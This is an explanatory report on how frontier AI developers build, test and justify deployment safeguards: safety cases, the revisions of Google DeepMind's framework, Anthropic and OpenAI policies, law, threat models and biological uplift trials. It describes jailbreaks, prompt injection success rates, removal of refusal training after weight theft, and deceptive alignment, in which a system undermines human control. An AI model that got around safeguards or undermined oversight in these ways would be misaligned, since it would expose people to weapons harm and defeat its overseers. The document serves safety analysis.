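# Deployment mitigation plans for frontier AI: building safeguards, testing them and arguing that they suffice

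## What a deployment mitigation plan is

A deployment mitigation plan sets out how a developer will make an AI model with a dangerous capability safe enough to release. It covers the protections, the tests of those protections and the written argument that they suffice. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that writes software, summarises contracts and helps students with chemistry, but that could also, without protections, coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The company must keep the weapons help from the few customers who would use it, while leaving the model useful to everyone else. It must also convince someone with the power to stop the release that the protections work.

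Developers faced a version of this problem in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies added these safeguards without knowing whether the models were that dangerous.

### Frontier models and capability thresholds

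These plans apply to frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. As systems improve, a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify today. Frontier models are difficult to safeguard because they are general-purpose. Much of the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone growing a pathogen, and a developer cannot easily remove the harmful uses without losing the beneficial ones.

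A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed in advance to adding protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists such thresholds among the elements they share. The term "deployment mitigation" comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of a policy first published in 2024. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that researchers set a CCL by tracing the paths through which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the least ability it would need to play a part in that harm.

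Biological weapons share a category with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model reaches the CCL for this category if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats what a library book teaches gives very little uplift. A lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), covers risks that are significant but not severe.

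A developer may still release a model that reaches a CCL. The CCL describes inherent risk, the risk with no safeguards in place, but the decision to release depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working.

### Misuse and misalignment

The danger in the opening case is misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm. Misalignment is a fault in the model itself, which pursues goals its developer did not intend. Researchers call the worst version deceptive alignment, in which an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

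Misuse and misalignment call for different plans. A would-be weapon maker is outside the company and has only the access it sells, while a misaligned model is already inside the company, whose staff use it first. Google DeepMind therefore asks for misuse mitigations only before a model goes to outsiders, but extends its misalignment mitigations to internal work it considers high-risk, such as having the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research.

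### Why the weights matter

A safeguard is any measure that makes a deployed model harder to misuse or limits the harm from its misbehaviour. Most safeguards are deployment mitigations, which change how the model behaves in use or limit who can use it. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, since anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

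Suppose a customer asks for help with a pathogen. The request goes to the company's servers, where a classifier guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, may block it. If the request gets through, it reaches a model trained to refuse such requests, and the classifier guard then screens the answer. The company keeps a record, and staff can close the account if the customer keeps trying. Nearly all of this depends on the company running the servers.

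Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where there is no classifier guard, no record and no account to close. The stolen model still has its refusal training, but a little further training can remove it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that weights need close guarding because access to them "allows removal of most safeguards". A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download, known as an open-weight release, chooses to accept the same loss of safeguards and cannot fix copies already downloaded. Changes to what the model knows, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data, have a better chance of surviving.

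A deployment mitigation plan assumes that the model's weights do not leak. If they do, even a careful argument based on classifiers and account bans no longer applies.

### The loop

Google DeepMind's procedure and similar ones at other leading developers can be summarized in seven steps. For the model in the opening case, those steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Tests show the model approaching a threshold. These are capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do without safeguards. The developer sets an alarm somewhat below the CCL, to leave time to prepare.
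2. A team builds safeguards aimed at the capability in question: refusal training on biology, a classifier guard, identity checks for some customers, perhaps a bounty for outsiders who report weaknesses.
3. The team tests those safeguards against a threat model, which is a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. A test of this sort is an assurance evaluation. Much of it is red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and hunt for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one need not start afresh with each question.
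4. Where the attackers get through, the team goes back to building, and then tests again.
5. Once the results look good enough, the team estimates the residual risk and writes a safety case: a structured, reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
6. A governance body accepts or rejects the argument. Without its acceptance the release does not go ahead.
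7. After release, the company watches for attacks and incidents, and reopens the safety case if it learns something that undermines the argument. It also needs a response protocol, the agreed steps for detecting, grading and fixing a safeguard failure and for dealing with the users involved.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's most capable models, addresses misuse in much the same order, from threat models and threshold assessments to the safeguards' coverage and their robustness under attack.

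In step 5, Google DeepMind lets its assessors consider other factors as well as test results. These are how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds given the models others have already made available. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, one more release may add little risk. Reasoning this way is fine for a single decision, but if every developer does it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind concedes that some of its mitigations will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

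### Why one pass is not enough

Testing safeguards once is not enough, because a test covers only the attacks its testers thought of, and attackers keep devising new ones. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that models had become better at resisting prompt injection, an attack that plants hostile instructions in the text a model processes. But sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

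If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that figure means 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.07. The safeguard would then stop 93% of single attempts, but an attacker who made fifty would get through about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because some never find a method that works. The calculation still shows why refusal training alone is a weak defence, and why it helps to notice a hostile user on the third attempt and close the account. Developers call this layering of safeguards defence in depth.

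Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, and a team rarely gets the balance right on the first attempt. A classifier guard that blocked every mention of a dangerous virus would obstruct infectious-disease doctors as well as weapon makers. Dragan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that mitigations may slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities.

The problem is acute in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it withheld the model from the general public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders, and Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) that they got it without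 the usual guardrails. The safeguard was to restrict who could use the model, which spares defenders from refusals but depends heavily on the vetting.

The model itself also changes. Developers release updated versions, and users find better ways of prompting a model or connect it to new tools. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment when a new version has gained meaningful abilities that could undermine the reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. An illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools; once the improvement exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. An estimate of marginal risk can also go out of date quickly even if the developer changes nothing, because open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International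 AI Safety Report*.

### Where safety cases come from

The safety case is much older than the AI industry. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces it in Britain to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, which requires a nuclear plant to have a licence before it can operate. An adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. In other industries, safety had mostly meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thoroughly examining its own hazards. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988, and the railways adopted them too.

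In these British schemes, the operator writes the case because whoever creates a risk must manage it. An independent regulator can prohibit the activity if it finds serious shortcomings. Wilkinson thought preparing the case did more good than the finished document. For example, one offshore operator noticed while preparing its case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

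The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers took four years to produce it without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft. He said it left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and called the result "paper safety". He still thought safety cases invaluable, but wanted them to be short, written in-house and renamed "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming there were none.

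Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers have borrowed the whole safety case method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an engineering safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is decommissioned, whereas AI developers mostly argue, once a model exists, that tests have found nothing unacceptable. They observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), likewise tells British inspectors to expect an iterative process, with lessons applied before each new stage. The loop answers part of this criticism, since it iterates and continues after release. But although Google DeepMind applies some mitigations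 during training, it requires a safety case only when a model has reached a CCL, and by then it has already made many of the design decisions.

The reviewer also differs: a nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval, whereas Google DeepMind's safety cases go to what it calls the appropriate governance function, which is part of the company. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed much of the April 2026 revision but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

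## The written procedures and how they have been revised

Leading developers publish their rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These documents are good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but they are no evidence that its safeguards work and little evidence that it follows its own rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The following spring, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model and its tests. Google did not make clear in its statement whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

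### Graded levels in version 1.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) sorted deployment mitigations into four levels. Level 0 was ordinary safety training and filters. Level 1 added safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic red teaming. At level 2, the safeguards had to keep incidents below a limit set in advance. Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a robustness target, and would release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met it. Level 3 was for capabilities that users should not be able to reach at all, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that how to achieve this technically was an open research problem.

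Level 2 involves deciding how many incidents are tolerable, then testing whether the safeguards keep incidents below that number. But the scheme was less strict than it looks, because Google DeepMind gave no figure for the tolerable number, called the levels illustrative, and put off deciding which level each CCL needed.

Google DeepMind was also unusually specific on two other points. It aimed to evaluate its models every time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model triggered the alarm before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols to ensure that no model at a CCL was released without those safeguards.

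### A single process in version 2.0

In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the levels for deployment mitigations and adopted one process for every misuse CCL. It based the process on the old level 2 and said the same steps extended naturally to the risks it had reserved level 3 for.

The process began with a suite of safeguards, including, "as appropriate", safety fine-tuning (refusal training), misuse filtering and detection, and response protocols. The team then assessed the safeguards' robustness through assurance evaluations and threat modelling, and went back to improve them. The assessment took the form of a safety case, which a corporate governance body had to find adequate before general release. After release, more red teaming and revised threat models would keep the safety case up to date.

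Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a more rigorous process, and in one respect it was, because every misuse CCL now called for a safety case. It was also more flexible. With a fixed level, the developer has to know in advance which protections a capability needs, and a checklist written for pathogens would be a poor fit for computer intrusion. But the new process had no equivalent of level 2's ceiling on incidents or preset robustness target. It required a governance body to find the safety case adequate, without stating how to measure adequacy.

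The review also applied only to "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. The company could therefore release a restricted preview without the review.

Version 2.0 named the people in charge more clearly than any later version. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. The promise to pause became a weaker statement that the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

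### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the review to all external releases. It also specified the factors a safety case could take into account and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

Version 3.0 also changed how Google DeepMind defines danger. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the cyber thresholds if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it reaches the threshold if its help adds expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened the definitions to pick out the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Expected harm is closer to what matters than cost, but it is harder to check. A tester can measure what an attack costs with and without the model.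 Estimating harm also requires assumptions about who would attack, how often, and how well the victims would defend themselves.

Version 3.1 (April 2026) added the TCLs and put a residual risk assessment before the safety case. In July 2026 Google DeepMind listed no later version, and Google still assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both CCLs and TCLs in October. The table compares the rules for misuse across the four versions.

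| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | Safety case, at level 2 | Safety case at each CCL | Safety case at each CCL | Residual risk assessment at each TCL or CCL, with a safety case added at a CCL |
| Condition for release | Safeguards meet a preset target (level 2) | Governance body finds the case adequate | Governance function finds the case adequate | Governance function finds the residual risk acceptable |
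| Releases covered | Deployment in general | General availability only | All external releases | All external releases |
| If safeguards are not ready | Company would pause or add protocols | Company may pause | No mention of a pause | No mention of a pause |
| Other developers' conduct | No mention | Adoption of the framework may depend on it | A factor in assessing each model | A factor in assessing each model |

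An unacceptable risk still blocks release under version 3.1. What has gone is the sentence about putting development on hold.

Smaller edits mostly loosen the wording. A safety case in version 2.0 had to show that severe risks were "minimised to an appropriate level", and in version 3.1 that they are "reduced to an acceptable level". Minimising a risk means reducing it for as long as more can be done, whereas a developer can stop once the risk is acceptable. In version 3.0 Google DeepMind believed it could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, and version 3.1 omits "reliably". One edit makes the wording stricter. Version 3.0's example of effective mitigation was a risk substantially lower than that of the same model without safeguards, while version 3.1's is that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards at all. The newer standard is better because a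 very large risk can still be large after a large reduction.

### The misuse process in version 3.1

The process starts when an assessment finds that a model has reached a misuse threshold. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It may skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, provided the governance function would accept the residual risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

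A team then builds safeguards against the capability in question. Google DeepMind gives these examples:

- safety post-training, such as refusal training;
- monitoring and analysis of how people use the model;
- account moderation;
- jailbreak detection and patching;
- user verification;
- bug bounties.

None of these is required. Once a model has reached a threshold, the company decides which to use based on the threats at the time.

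Next comes the residual risk assessment, which draws on tests and threat modelling. Google DeepMind names five factors that it could take into account.

1. **Effectiveness.** Tests on the protected model might show that it refuses so often, and resists jailbreaks so well, that attackers are unlikely to succeed.
2. **What could go wrong later.** This covers how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and whether someone might bypass, switch off or subvert the safeguards.
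3. **Scope.** A small private deployment may carry much less risk than a public one.
4. **Other public models.** This is marginal risk, judged by whether a rival's model at the same threshold has weaker safeguards.
5. **History.** If people have rarely tried to misuse models of this kind, the safeguards need not be so strong.

Safeguard tests directly measure only the first factor. Much of the rest depends on what Google DeepMind calls "expert-driven estimates", and the company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It publishes no rule for combining the factors. Two careful assessors with the same red-team results could reach opposite conclusions because one thought attacks were rarer.

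The fifth factor is least reliable for biological weapons. Past attempts involved models that could give a novice little help, so a record of few incidents may mean only that the models were not yet worth misusing. The factor is more useful for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave a record.

If the model has reached a CCL, the team adds a safety case. In version 3.0 the residual risk assessment was itself the safety case, and it is unclear from Google DeepMind's glossary what a separate one adds. For a misuse safety case, the glossary suggests considering the effectiveness of mitigations, the scope of deployment, other public models and the history of related events. These are four of the five factors already in the residual risk assessment. The safety case does have to be an argument that someone can assess, so perhaps it is meant to be more rigorous.

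A model that has reached only a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case, because Google DeepMind treats the lower tier "proportionately". The lower tier covers some models that earlier versions of the framework would not have covered. But chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the only misuse category with a TCL, so a model just short of the cyber CCL does not trigger the process, although the company may well apply its ordinary safeguards. The boundary between the tiers determines whether a safety case is required, but it is vague. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the two thresholds for these weapons differ only in that one concerns "significant" harm and the other "severe" harm, and Google DeepMind does not explain the difference in practice.

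The governance function then decides whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, but the same commentary notes that it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 at least named the councils involved.

After release, monitoring or an incident report may lead the company to update the assessment, the safety case or the safeguards. Material changes to a safety case go back to the governance function. The wording on updating the safety case has also softened, from "will be updated" in version 2.0 to "may be" in version 3.1.

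### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

The marginal-risk clause lets a company cite another company's weak safeguards as a reason to release its own model. In the clause's defence, withholding the second model doesn't stop anyone who can already get the same help from the first, and it deprives legitimate users of the second.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a related argument about whole companies. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

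The argument for the clause depends on whether the same attackers would defeat both models. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against 30% of attackers and the new model's fail against 10%. If everyone in the 10% could have got help from the rival anyway, the new release adds no risk. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 7% of attackers (0.7 × 0.1) would fail to get help from the rival but get it from the new model.

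Marginal-risk reasoning gets worse when several developers use it. If ten equally capable models each have safeguards that fail independently against 10% of attackers, the first release helps 10% of attackers. The tenth adds only 3.9 percentage points (0.9⁹ × 0.1), because most of the attackers it fails to stop can already get help from an earlier model. Its marginal risk is less than half that of the first. Each developer can truthfully report that it added little, yet after the tenth release 65% of attackers (1 − 0.9¹⁰) can get help from at least one model. The figures are invented and real failures overlap, but the pattern holds whenever the overlap is partial.

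Developers can also justify weaker safeguards by citing one another. If company A relaxes its safeguards because company B's are weak, B may later point to A. The company making the comparison has an interest in the answer, and it probably knows less about its rival's safeguards than about its own, since developers don't want to publish details of how their classifiers work.

Google DeepMind's rules for protecting model weights show how such a clause can loosen over time. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind could lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0 onwards, its example of when it could do so is a model no more capable than public ones "that have weaker security applied". The example includes no condition about harm, so other developers' weaker security is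 a sufficient reason.

The clause is well justified when the rival model is equally capable and has open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The justification is weak if the rival only hosts its model, since it might soon fix the safeguards, and the estimate of marginal risk would then be wrong for a model Google DeepMind has already released. Google DeepMind does not distinguish the two cases or commit to redoing the comparison when a rival improves its safeguards.

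OpenAI attached more conditions to a similar clause in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it would let outsiders see when and how often a company relied on the clause. Google DeepMind's process has no equivalent, and its parallel process for misalignment leaves out the rival-model factor.

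### Anthropic's and OpenAI's procedures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the current version on Anthropic's website in early December.

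For each threshold, the newer policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such AI make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

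Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is more concrete than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic commits to maintaining classifier guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (its name for classifiers trained from a written list of rules), along with controlled exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. Google DeepMind commits to following a process and lists safeguards only as possibilities. Outside testers could in principle check Anthropic's commitment on classifiers by comparing today's versions with the first ones. The drawback is that protections that were adequate for the models of 2025 may be too weak for later ones.

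For novel weapons, the gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is wider. This threshold concerns AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that even such a team be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for known weapons to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers advice on detecting and responding to the threat. It says it expects to meet its own recommendation for the lower threshold, but does not say so for this one. Google DeepMind had a separate threshold in version 1.0 for models that help experts develop novel biological threats, and dropped it in version 2.0.

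Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both take competitors into account. Anthropic starts from a company plan and adds commitments that apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations. Google DeepMind starts from an assessment of its own model and may be less strict if other developers are lax. Anthropic's arrangement gives rivals a reason to improve, at least in theory, but it also means that the more ambitious standard may never apply.

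GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. But GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

All three companies keep the decision in-house. At OpenAI, under version 2, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Staff write separate reports on what a model can do and on whether its safeguards suffice, which is sensible because someone then has to argue for the safeguards separately. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

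Anthropic involves outsiders a little more than the others do. Since version 3.2, according to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Its power over reviews does not let it veto releases. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate" and decides for itself when that is.

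The three companies also publish different things. Anthropic issues redacted risk reports that explain its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One goal, reported in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method that matched all its bug-bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. Most of these policies don't offer a public target with both a deadline and a benchmark, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one. OpenAI committed in version 2 to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports on its models, but its framework does not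 oblige it to publish the safety case. It aims to share mitigation plans with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

None of the three policies is binding on its own, because each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them. Google DeepMind has done so three times in two years.

### What the law adds

Two sets of legal duties now apply to these policies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that covers how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy. If it changes the framework materially,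 it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law thus requires companies to keep their own promises but does not set the level of protection. A developer takes on more legal risk the more it promises and the more precisely it does so. This may be one reason for vague wording, though no company has said so.

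In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document written from a developer's perspective, gives an idea of the paperwork involved. Its sections cover deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the effectiveness of mitigations, monitoring after release, and reports on each model. An earlier version (METR, 2025) included independent external assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents that depend on their severity, a clear allocation of responsibility, and a review of the framework at least once a year. The Code goes further than SB 53 in one important way, by having developers send their model reports to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which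 can question the reasoning.

The European rules also contain a narrow marginal-risk clause. In METR's version, the duty to protect unreleased weights applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. Stealing a model adds little risk if a better one is free to download. Marginal-risk reasoning is most secure in this case, which concerns theft rather than safeguards in use.

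In response to the new duties, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, while Google DeepMind has apparently kept to a single framework, a choice that *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the most serious dangers. By "catastrophic" it means risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas SB 53's definition includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Because the documents are separate, outsiders must now work out which of a company's promises a regulator can enforce.

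### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve would score 52%, so companies could close a good part of the shortfall without new research.

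The researchers found that companies generally failed to define quantitative risk tolerances, to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks. Of these gaps, the lack of risk tolerances matters most for deployment mitigations, because a developer cannot say how robust a classifier guard must be until it knows how much harm it is prepared to accept. It could then derive targets for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that may get through or the hours of expert effort that a jailbreak should take. Without a tolerance, a red team can report what it found but cannot say whether the result is good enough, so the governance body has to decide case by case.

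The percentages depend on the study's criteria and marking. They are also based only on written policies, so a company with excellent safeguards and a terse policy would score badly. The study predates version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores do not describe the current texts. But neither revision added a figure for how often the company's safeguards may fail. Google DeepMind still requires an "acceptable" level of residual risk, and Anthropic a "strong argument".

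## Threat models and uplift trials

How much protection a capability needs depends on who might misuse it and what currently stops them. A filter that blocks an impulsive novice may barely slow a trained biologist, who may not need the model at all. Developers assess both factors in a threat model before they choose safeguards.

### Attackers, steps and bottlenecks

A threat model starts with a list of possible attackers, sorted by skill and resources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates individuals and small groups with limited means, who might try to make a known chemical or biological weapon, from better-resourced teams that might try to create a new one. The first group is probably much larger, but its members need far more help.

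The developer then breaks the harmful project into steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) uses a chain that runs from acquiring materials through production and delivery to evading defences. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For each step, the developer asks what a given kind of attacker would lack and whether the model supplies it. The steps where most attempts would fail are the bottlenecks. A model that helps only with the other steps adds little danger, because attackers would have managed those anyway.

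Anthropic concentrates on biology for this reason. It considers radiological and nuclear projects limited mainly by access to materials, which a model cannot provide, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up biological work. Chemical weapons rank lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and the authorities would have chances to notice.

The choice of bottleneck can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 identifies the scarcity of world-leading specialists as the main barrier to novel weapons, so the threshold for those weapons concerns whether a model can replace such people. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, but that it did not cross the threshold. Mythos 5 would have crossed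 a threshold that required only significant help.

Threat models are weakest on the number of attackers. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic says it is unsure how skilled future attackers would be. According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that unnamed actors had sought its models' help with research that could have led to biological weapons. But a company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish, so nobody can tell from such reports how common these attempts are. Developers mostly fix the type of attacker in advance and measure how much a model helps that type, but they still have to assume how many such people there are.

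### Early warnings and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind bases its early warning evaluations on its threat models, so that they test the scenarios it is worried about and estimate how close a model is to a CCL. It also sets an alert threshold below each CCL, meant to show that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

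Suppose that a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, that scores are rising by 3 points a month, and that the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold can be no higher than 68. If the test can be wrong by 5 points, the threshold has to drop to 63. If the safeguards also take six months to build, and work starts only after an alert, it has to drop to 45, because a model just under the threshold could go unnoticed for four months before the six months of building began. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial estimated that recent classifiers for these weapons took teams of engineers months to develop. He advised companies to have safeguards ready before any trial shows they are needed.

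A test can also understate what a model will do once users equip it with tools. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test its models with the software and extra computing time that users are likely to add. If progress is too fast for the buffer, it may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on mitigations, but if the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may just adjust the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was set too low. However, the company's framework gives no figure for the buffer between the threshold and the CCL, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an adjustment was justified or merely convenient.

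Automated tests used to give many developers a clear answer because models did worse than experts, but this is no longer true in biology. On one test of practical virology, experts average 22%, and every Claude model that Anthropic compared in February 2026 scored higher. A high score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's help, so developers have turned to trials with people.

### Planning trials

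Anthropic's best-known trial asked people to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten participants, who worked for up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial for any of six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

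Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for the controls, an uplift of 2.53 times. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 produced an uplift of 1.70 times. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the trigger for its stronger tier of protections, ASL-3.

The measured uplift from Opus 4 was below the trigger, but the trial was too small to show that the true uplift was. An uplift of 2.8 times would have meant a score of 70%, which is within the 13-point margin Anthropic reported around the 63%. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway and called this a precaution, since it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic read the result correctly, because with groups of ten, a developer that waited for clear proof of danger could wait through several generations of models.

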